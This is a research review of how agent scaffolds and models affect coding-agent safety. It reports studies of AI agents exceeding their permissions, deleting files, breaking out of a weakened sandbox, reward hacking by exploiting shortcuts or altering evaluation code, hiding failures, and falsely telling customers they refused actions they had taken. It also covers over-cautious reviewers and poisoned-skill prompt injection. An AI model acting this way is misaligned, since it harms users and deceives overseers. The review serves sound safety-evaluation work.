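*SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents through poisoned skills. In its first setting, with 687 attacks, the malicious content is in the skill from the start and does its damage in a single task. In the second, with 192 attacks, the first task looks harmless, but when one of the skill's scripts finishes, it rewrites another file in the skill. The damage occurs when a later task uses the altered version.

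Of the eight configurations in the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest attack success rates and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had the lowest. To find out whether the model or the scaffold caused the difference, Ning and colleagues ran both models in OpenCode. In the table, "If used" is the success rate among runs in which the agent opened or ran the poisoned file, and "Refused" is the share of runs in which it explicitly declined to follow the malicious content.

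| Configuration | Fixed attack: ASR | If used | Refused | Rewriting attack: ASR | If used | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 9.4% | 41.5% | 14.1% |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenCode | 35.1% | 40.5% | 57.4% | 39.5% | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% | 69.3% | 77.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 76.1% | 85.6% | 4.3% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 1.0% |

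Moving GPT-5.4 from its vendor's own scaffold to OpenCode made it safer, by 10.2 points on the fixed attacks and 19.3 on the rewriting ones. The same change made Opus 4.7 less safe, by 7.7 and 30.1 points. This looks like an interaction between model and scaffold.

This doesn't quite prove an interaction between models and particular scaffolds, because the two models started in different scaffolds. If Claude Code were the safest scaffold for every model, OpenCode second and Codex the worst, the same four results would appear without any interaction. GPT-5.4 should then score 19.9% (50.0 − 30.1) on the rewriting attacks in Claude Code, and Opus 4.7 should score 58.8% (39.5 + 19.3) in Codex. Ning and colleagues didn't run either configuration. The reversal between the two Kimi models in AgentHazard is clearer evidence of an interaction, since both models ran in both scaffolds.

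Even with two cells missing, the test shows how much of the gap between the products remains when both models run in the same scaffold. On the fixed attacks, Codex with GPT-5.4 was 58.9 points worse than Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and 41.0 of those points remained when both models ran in OpenCode. On the rewriting attacks, the gap fell from 59.9 points to only 10.5 in OpenCode. Kimi K2.6, with a rate of 32.8%, resisted the rewriting attacks better than Opus 4.7 did in OpenCode.

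Claude Code looked almost immune to the rewriting attacks, but most of its advantage over Codex came from something other than a better model. Ning and colleagues credit a secure scaffold, which may give the scaffold too much credit. Dividing each success rate by its "if used" rate suggests that Opus 4.7 used the poisoned file in roughly 23% of rewriting runs in Claude Code and 74% in OpenCode. Much of the protection came from the agent never reaching the attack.

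Several features of the study could have affected these numbers. Each configuration ran once, and the 192 rewriting attacks come from only 12 pairs of tasks. The study chose which attacks to keep partly from trial runs on two agents, including Codex with GPT-5.4, which may have favoured attacks that work on that agent. Opus 4.7 designed the attacks, and in a side test of the fixed attacks, each designer did slightly better against the other company's model. Those differences were only about 5 points, too small to explain a 30-point change within one model.

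### Why the studies disagree

Two other benchmarks found large scaffold effects. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot, another agent scaffold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw. In TrojanBench, GLM-5.2's results barely changed between scaffolds, though Nanobot wasn't one of them.

*HarnessSafe* (2026) tests agents with planted material that stays with them from one stage of work to the next. Its composite safety score (higher is better) was 39.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code and 62.3 for the same model in Codex. Across different models in Claude Code, the score ranged from 22.7 to 58.7.

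The last two columns of the table below give the difference between the highest and lowest result. Differences are in percentage points, except for *HarnessSafe*, where they are points on its safety score.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Attack | Permissions | Changing the model | Changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | 5 models, 1 scaffold | instructions in project text | open shell, no network | 29 | not tested |
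| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | 5 models, 1 simple set-up | hidden comments on GitHub | imitation tools | 19 | 19, by adding a filter |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 models in 4 scaffolds | code on the task's path | not stated, email could leave | 22 to 31 | 2 to 9 |
| Ning and colleagues, fixed | 5 models in OpenCode, 2 of them also in native scaffolds | poisoned skill, one task | no outside network | 41 | 8 to 10 |
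| Ning and colleagues, rewriting | same | skill altered for a later task | no outside network | 19 | 19 to 30 |
| *HarnessSafe* | several models in Claude Code, 1 of them also in Codex | material that persists between stages | permission checks skipped | 36 | 23 |
| CIPR | 1 model in 2 scaffolds, 2 models in Codex | commands in test and settings files | no approvals, network open | under 1 | 15 |

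The choice of models explains some of the disagreement. CIPR's two models were closely related, while TrojanBench included one that was far more resistant than the other three.

The kind of attack probably explains more. The two rows for Ning and colleagues have the same models, scaffolds and containers, yet the model matters about four times as much as the scaffold for the fixed skill attacks and no more than the scaffold for the rewriting attacks. The rewriting attacks need a chain of events. The agent has to run a particular script in one task and load the altered skill in the next, and scaffolds differ in how they find skills and how much of them they load. When *HarnessSafe* removed the step in which planted material persists, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, so how a scaffold handles saved material can decide whether an attack succeeds. If a payload runs as soon as the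 agent does its job, the scaffold has fewer chances to affect the result. TrojanBench and the fixed skill attacks are closer to that kind, and both have small scaffold effects.

Aider's poor result in *NameTrap* doesn't fit this explanation well. The explanation also doesn't account for a disagreement between two benchmarks about strong models. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds, and used a harmless twin of each task to check that the agent could do the work. It found that the choice of scaffold made more difference to the safety of stronger models, while weaker ones were vulnerable on all of them. In TrojanBench, however, Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four models and one of the two that the scaffold affected least. *V3AST-Bench* differs from TrojanBench in including harmful requests from the user as well as planted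 material, and in letting the scaffolds keep their own tools. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

Averaging over attacks can hide a scaffold effect just as averaging over models can. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) planted malicious setup instructions in repositories and tested Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent on them, with the same model in each. Claude Code was better at detecting one version of an attack, apparently because it pauses before running a command. Copilot's agent was better at detecting a close variant, which the study attributes to the security advice in its prompt. A benchmark that averaged over equal numbers of the two versions would find little difference between the scaffolds, even though they fail on different versions.

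The largest study to vary both model and scaffold has the same limitation, and it includes no attacker targeting the agent. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the foundation behind OpenClaw, ran 12 models in five scaffolds on everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant, and graded each run for both correctness and safety. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. Individual models' pass rates varied more between scaffolds than these averages did. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of attempts in Claude Code and at least 62.6% in each of the other four, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code.

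The model has usually mattered more for attacks that an agent meets and triggers within one task, and a developer who can change only one thing to prevent them should probably change the model. The scaffold seems to matter at least as much when an attack has to survive from one task to the next, though few models have been moved between scaffolds to test this. Neither conclusion covers products with their sandboxes and approval prompts turned on. Rerunning TrojanBench with each scaffold's own tools and default permissions would be a fairer test of whether the model affects safety more than the scaffold does. If the scaffolds were still within 10 points of one another, Yang and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

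## Does a scaffold change the model's behaviour or only the test?

A model can get different safety scores in two scaffolds even if it is equally careful in both, because a scaffold can change the question before the model reads it. Suppose a bias test describes Robert and Margaret in a phone shop and asks which of them is bad with technology. The passage doesn't say, so the right choice is "Not answerable". But the scaffold splits the task into smaller questions and sends each to the model separately. One of them asks only whether Robert or Margaret is more likely to struggle with a new phone. The model names one of them, the scaffold turns the name into a final choice, and the test records a biased answer, though the model might have chosen "Not answerable" if it had seen that option.

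### Six models in three research scaffolds

David Gringras of Harvard University looked for this problem in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which first appeared in March 2026 and reached its current form in October. The study ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, with direct access (one question, one answer) and in three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
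- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

Four benchmarks tested social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous). Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data, but added one model and the sycophancy test to the plan later.

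Across 60,112 scored responses, models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time with direct access, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within 2 points of direct access, a margin Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter, but map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, the model 1.5% and the benchmark 15.1%. The scaffold's share looks small partly because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, with 90.8% safe answers on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy under direct access. The total also includes differences between single responses, which the shares calculated earlier for AgentHazard leave out. If we count only the variation explained by the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the model accounts for roughly 60% and the other two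 for roughly 20% each.

### Where the answer options went

To find out why map-reduce did so badly, Gringras recorded what the model received in 723 map-reduce calls. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 calls that split up a question, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. The final call received the original question with its options, but it worked from the workers' answers, nearly all of which had been given without them.

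A second version of map-reduce gave the options to every worker. The table shows the number of safe answers to the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
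| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Most of Opus 4.6's apparent loss of safety on these questions disappeared once the workers could see the options. Llama 4's loss must have some other cause. The new version also included an instruction to consider the options, so restoring the missing text may not explain the whole recovery.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. When five models reasoned at length about 200 whole questions, their accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

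Another experiment measured the effect of question format alone. Five models answered 220 questions in two versions, one with answer options and one without.

| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

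The format changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple-choice options but lost by 75.0% to 60.0% without them. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers by reading the chosen letter, while a language model judged the free-text answers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 5-to-20-point gaps came from the format and how much from the scoring.

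Removing the options raised the BBQ and TruthfulQA scores in the format experiment, but losing them seems to have lowered the scores in map-reduce. The likely reason is that every call in the format experiment received the whole question, and the judge could accept "the passage doesn't say" in the model's own words. In map-reduce, the workers received only a fragment of the question, and the final call still had to pick a letter.

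### Findings that depended on the scorer

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used keywords to decide whether a model had refused a request. When Gringras replaced this scorer with a language-model judge, only one of five exploratory findings stayed much the same. The measured share of map-reduce calls that leaked harmful information, in one set, fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. DeepSeek had appeared to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests in a scaffold, but the new scores showed a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. Keyword scoring works badly on agents because an agent may reason at length about a request before refusing it, and the scorer can count that reasoning as partial compliance.

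Bugs in a test can look like effects of the scaffold. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a scoring program read the pronoun "I" as answer option I. One framework produced long replies that often began with "I can determine", while another usually produced a single letter, so the bug created a 48-point gap between them. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. A separate bug left the answer options out of the prompts, so no model chose "unknown", and the frameworks appeared to make every model more biased. Gringras found both bugs by reading the raw inputs and outputs, after repeating the statistical analysis in different ways had not exposed them.

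### Changes in behaviour that the averages hide

Some of the scaffolds' effects can't come from missing options. The multi-agent scaffold's critic made models slightly better at identifying BBQ passages that didn't contain the answer, raising accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. But when the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because the critic made the models too cautious.

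A follow-up kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the reviewing instructions. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2 but by only 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 18.7 points. A scaffold can therefore change how a model responds even when the model receives the full question.

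The pooled result for the multi-agent scaffold, a drop of 0.8 points, hides most of this. The table shows each scaffold's average change from direct access across the models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Over-refusal | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

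Averaging over models hides even more. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but on the same questions Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. This cut the gap between them from 38 points to 2.4, so someone who chose Opus 4.6 because it resists sycophancy would have lost almost all of that advantage over Llama 4 by running it in map-reduce.

One possible explanation is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's political views or opinions. Opus 4.6 included these in about half of the cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Opus 4.6 scored 46.0% when the sub-questions left them out, close to its result with direct access, and 18.7% when they were included. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the two groups contain different questions, so it suggests a cause but doesn't establish one.

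### How much of this applies to coding agents?

These specific numbers don't carry over to coding agents. The benchmarks involve no attacker, repository or harmful command, and the scaffolds are simple research designs without permission checks or sandboxes. So a 2-point average change in answers to questions about bias or truthfulness is no reason to expect a 2-point change in attack success rate.

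A model's text answers are a poor guide to its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. The wording also changed, because the version with tools named them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models and found that changing the system prompt moved the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. The system prompt is part of the scaffold, so scaffolds may affect actions much more than they affected answers in Gringras's tests.

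The mechanism carries over to coding tasks, which rarely have answer options to lose, because context compression can drop the user's instructions. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the scaffold compressed the history. After compression, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compression reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

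*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of a shorter history from the effect of a missing rule. Agents overstepped the user's limits in 87% of runs when the summary of the history omitted those limits, and in none when it kept them. The 87% figure comes from four "high-yield" kinds of task, so it is probably far above the usual rate.

The problem is milder in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 sessions and finds that summaries kept about 81% of the users' constraints. But the summaries lost instructions about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover the description of a program from the program's files, but an order not to touch the production database may exist only in the conversation.

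An agent that misses an order because its scaffold dropped it hasn't become more willing to disobey. The user is still at risk, because the scaffold would also drop the order in ordinary use. A missing answer option, by contrast, matters only in a test that has answer options. When a tester finds that some text never reached the model, it is useful to know whether that text would also go missing in deployment.

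Lost text can't explain every difference between coding agents, though. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent on byte-identical repositories, and they still differed in which attacks they caught.

### An agent that can break a bank's rules

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, November 2026) comes closer to coding agents because its models could take actions. It simulated a retail bank with 13 tools for actions such as refunding a fee or executing a transfer, and a manual of conduct rules based largely on EU law. Four models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 runs. A program checked the actions the agent executed and the messages it sent.

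In the pipeline, the bank's software gathered the facts and the model returned a list of actions. The other four scaffolds let the model call tools one at a time. Three of these four each changed one thing: the model had to search for the rules, it received a long customer history, or a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done.

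| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Average | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

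The averages differ by only 4.8 points, but Qwen's results span 11.5 points. Qwen was the best of the four models with a reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules. Missing text may again partly explain this. Across all four models, agents broke a rule in 17.1% of the runs in which the search found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% when it found one.

The rank changes don't establish that the scaffolds affected the models differently, because a test for this was inconclusive (p = 0.07). If the scaffolds affected every model equally, chance would produce results at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Qwen showed a clear scaffold effect and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not, but noise could produce that difference even if the true effects were equal.

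The evidence for the reviewer's effect is stronger. Compared with the plain tool loop, adding the reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of runs without causing more wrongful refusals. It didn't help with the deadline for withdrawing from a loan, presumably because the reviewing copy made the same mistake in counting days.

Huyut also compared what the agents did with what they told the customer. In 26% of the violations, the agent denied taking the action it had taken. Typically, it processed a loan withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer it couldn't because the deadline had passed. Anyone scoring only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The 26% is approximate because the customer's scripted second message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged these denials. The share was highest in the pipeline, at 41%, so scoring only conversations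 would have understated that scaffold's violations the most.

### Checks for a coding-agent study

A coding-agent study should log the exact text of every model call, including calls by subagents and calls made after the scaffold has compressed the history. It should also record the tool descriptions and the model version that answered. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. Logs can also expose faults in the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that one scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark it was supposed to be tested on.

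With such a log, a tester can check whether the planted instruction reached the model, and whether the user's restrictions were still in its input just before it did something harmful. Testers can record this log with some commercial products too. With the command-line version of Codex, for example, they can place a recording server between the scaffold and the model. If important text is missing from the model's input, the next step is to put it back and run the test again, as Gringras did with the answer options.

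Wherever possible, the score should depend on observed effects, such as a stolen file arriving at a dummy server. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), most agent safety benchmarks use a language model as the judge, even though such judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output. Checks on the state of the computer are more reliable but harder to write for new kinds of harm. Final effects alone can also mislead. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cases in which agents altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. A study should also record attempted actions, to distinguish a model that attempted no harm from one whose attempts were blocked by the sandbox.

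Some harms, such as a subtly misleading report, still need a judge. Every configuration should then have the same one, but that isn't enough to make the scores comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why with a simple formula. If $\alpha$ is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

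TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Scaffolds could easily cause such a difference in the judge's errors, since one may produce a short record of its actions and another may produce pages of reasoning.

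To correct for this, people have to grade a sample of runs from each configuration, ideally without knowing which scaffold produced them. That gives an estimate of both error rates, and the true rate follows from

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The correction matters most for the safest configurations. If 2% of attacks actually succeed, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag 6.7% of attacks as successful, and almost three-quarters of those will be false positives.

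## Does the scaffold affect sabotage and other misconduct without an attacker?

A coding agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. The folder contains no planted instructions, and one of the files is an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four coding agents in the test deleted that file.

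### From sabotage to overdoing the job

The deletion wasn't sabotage, which requires the agent to covertly undermine the task or its overseers. Tests of sabotage measure either ability or tendency. To measure ability, researchers tell the agent to do something harmful in secret and record whether it succeeds. To measure tendency, they give the agent an opportunity and record whether it takes it. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) classifies SHADE-Arena, a 2025 benchmark, as an ability test because it measured how well models could avoid detection. A high score on such a test doesn't mean a model would sabotage anything on its own initiative.

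Less serious misconduct is more common. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing the expected test answers into the program. An agent can also exceed its permissions, as in the tidying example, or hide a failure by leaving it out of its final report. These categories are not always easy to separate. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, found that Gemini sometimes deleted the test files after its code had passed. The benchmark classifies this as misbehaviour but not reward hacking, although it counts any other change to the test files as reward hacking.

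A scaffold could affect all of these kinds of misconduct. An instruction to keep working until every test passes might encourage reward hacking, while an instruction to list every failed step might discourage hiding failures. Tools limit what an agent can do. For example, it can't rewrite the tests if it has no way to edit them. More autonomy gives the user fewer chances to object. Memory might let an agent continue a covert plan across sessions. Context compression might drop a failed test from the history, and the final report would then omit it even if the model had no tendency to hide failures. Prompts and tool outputs might also make the setting look like an evaluation, which could lead the model to behave better than it otherwise would.

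Very few studies have checked any of this by running the same model in several real coding products. Two studies from one team cover agents that exceed their permissions, and one study of reward hacking moved two models to a different scaffold. None of the three measures sabotage or isolates the effect of memory. The field is so new that *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only one paper on agents that exceed their permissions during innocent tasks.

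### Exceeding permissions in four coding agents

*Overeager Coding Agents* uses 500 tasks with no attacker. Each task has a safe way to finish and at least one trap, such as a password file that the agent has no reason to open. A program checks the agent's commands and the files it leaves behind for specific signs that the agent fell into a trap. The agents ran without permission checks.

The same team then published *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same four agents with five models over 10,000 runs. It again used traps, but also counted a run as a violation if the agent added or deleted any file without being asked. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the table shows how often it exceeded its permissions.

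| Scaffold | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

In both studies, changing the scaffold moved Sonnet 4.6's rate by more than 25 percentage points. But OpenHands was the safest scaffold in one study and the least safe in the other.

The scoring rule is the most likely reason. *SNARE* also put pressure on the agents and sent extra runs to the kinds of task where each configuration misbehaved most, but it did this for every scaffold, and Gemini CLI's rate hardly changed. OpenHands may create more files as it works, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule counts file changes that a user would have accepted. Some of the added pressure also makes the result harder to interpret. One phrase that *SNARE* appended to requests, "Feel free to clean up anything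 else", arguably authorised the deletions that *SNARE* then counted as violations.

The narrower rule in *Overeager Coding Agents* is closer to what a user would object to, though it isn't perfect either. When a person checked 50 runs, 76% of those the rule had flagged were real violations, and all the false alarms came from one type of task. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rate to the way it asks before continuing. This is plausible, and doing less work doesn't explain the low rate, since OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others. But they didn't test the explanation by turning this behavior off, and they excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

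*SNARE* reports that the scaffold accounts for 56% of the variation between configurations, the model for 21% and their interaction for 23%. These shares are calculated from log-odds. The table below shows the shares calculated from the percentages instead, using sums of squares. It covers every model that ran in all four scaffolds, first with OpenHands and then without it.

| Study and scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
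|---|---|---|---|
| *Overeager Coding Agents*, all four | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| *Overeager Coding Agents*, without OpenHands | 12% | 38% | 49% |
| *SNARE*, all four | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| *SNARE*, without OpenHands | 50% | 9% | 41% |

In *SNARE*, nearly all of the scaffold's share comes from OpenHands, which the broader scoring rule seems to have affected most. Among the three scaffolds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the model and its interaction with the scaffold matter much more than the scaffold itself. For example, GLM-5 exceeded its permissions in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and 23.0% in Codex, while Sonnet 4.6 did so more often in Claude Code than in Codex. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, the scaffold keeps a larger share when OpenHands is excluded, but much of that share comes from Sonnet 4.6's high rate in Claude Code.

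In both studies, Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in Claude Code, its native scaffold, than in Codex. The gap was 22 points under the narrower rule and 8 under the broader one. This is the best available evidence that a commercial scaffold affects this kind of misconduct, though neither study identifies which part of the scaffold is responsible. *SNARE* also let each product choose its own models for side tasks, so part of its gap may come from different models rather than the scaffold.

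### Telling the agent what it may touch

Instructions may be one reason misconduct differs between scaffolds. In a separate experiment with 76 tasks in Claude Code, *Overeager Coding Agents* compared otherwise identical requests with and without a "Scope of consent" section. Removing the section raised the violation rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

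A scaffold could add a similar statement to every request, but the benefit would probably be smaller than these figures suggest. When the experimenters also varied the wording, the files and other features of the tasks, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results on the 76-task set were also unstable, as a repeat with MiniMax and no scope section produced a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The writer of a general scaffold instruction also wouldn't know which files matter, as the user does.

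A clearer lesson from the experiment is that a request listing the allowed actions mostly tests whether the agent can follow the list. If one product's scaffold adds such a list and another's doesn't, comparing them no longer measures how well each agent judges the limits for itself, though users of the first product do get more protection.

Developers' own results mostly compare models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports how often Anthropic's models used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If all three had the same sandbox, instructions and tools, the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 comes from the model. Even then, a customer couldn't learn from these results how much Claude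 Code contributes to the safety of Mythos 5.2.

### Reward hacking with the same model in two scaffolds

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build programs that predict a number or a category from a table of data. The agents could see their score on a public test set, and each task contained a shortcut that raised this score without making the program better. In one task, rows from the same person or device appeared in both the training data and the public test. A program could therefore look up earlier results for that person or device, but it would fail on a hidden test with new people or devices.

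In the main experiment, Prasad and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and four other models in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%), but in several comparisons both the model and the scaffold differed. They therefore reran GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode and matched each new run to a run on the same task in the model's native scaffold.

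| Model | Matched pairs | Native scaffold | OpenCode | Adjusted change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 50.9% | 58.0% | +4.7 points (−3.8 to +13.2) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 71.1% | 67.0% | −4.2 points (−11.4 to +3.3) |

The adjusted change gives equal weight to each combination of task, dataset size and instructions. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, and an effect of more than 15 points is very unlikely for either model. The scaffold seems to have mattered less here than for exceeding permissions.

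Prasad and colleagues also write that the scaffold doesn't explain the differences between models, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sonnet 4.6 was 20 points worse than GPT-5.4 when each ran in its native scaffold, but only 9 points worse when both ran in OpenCode. The two models' adjusted changes between scaffolds add up to about 9 points, with a rough interval from −2 to 20, so the scaffolds might explain none of the original gap or nearly all of it.

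It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is cheating. The judges counted a program as reward hacking even if it came to exploit the shortcut through ordinary optimisation rather than a deliberate trick. In half the runs, the instructions didn't warn about such shortcuts but did tell the agent to get the lowest error it could and never to stop.

Kimi's low reward-hacking rate illustrates how a scaffold problem could look like honesty. Kimi recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its reward-hacking rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. Prasad and colleagues can't tell whether the experiments are missing because the model made little effort or because the service returned empty or incomplete responses.

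Other reward-hacking studies do not settle whether the scaffold affects reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives every model the same tools and instructions in a scaffold built for the study, and attributes any difference in behaviour to training. Because it tests only one scaffold, its ranking of models may not hold in another. *EvilGenie* uses both native products and a standard scaffold, which is a better basis for separating the effects of model and scaffold if the same models run in both.

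*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five real AI research problems and the original evaluation code. Another agent then checked the logs for cheating, such as changes to the grading scripts. Claude Code ran Opus 4.5, Codex ran GPT-5.2 and the benchmark's own agent ran GPT-5, so each scaffold ran a different model. If Claude Code cheated more than the others, the cause could be Opus 4.5's training, Claude Code's instructions or the combination of the two. Running Opus 4.5 in the benchmark's own agent would help to separate these causes.

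### Instructions that make an agent admit problems

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports two tests in which the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that instructions added in the Codex scaffold substantially reduce these omissions.

Here the native scaffold compensates for a known weakness in the model. Someone who moves GPT-6.2 Sol from Codex to another scaffold might lose that protection without noticing, because the agent would still complete its ordinary tasks. They could copy the instructions, but these might not have the same effect alongside a different system prompt. An instruction that helps one model also may not help another.

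*BAITBENCH* included a rule against relying on leaked answers and similar shortcuts in half of its runs. The rule cut reward hacking by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.9 for Sonnet 4.6, but made no clear difference for the other five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, though this could be chance.

The rule also changed what agents wrote about their shortcuts. In cases where a model cheated on the same task both with and without the rule, Prasad and colleagues found that the share of agents that openly questioned the validity of their method rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the rule. Those agents still submitted the result. An instruction can therefore make an agent more candid without making it behave better, and a test of only the final program would miss the added candor.

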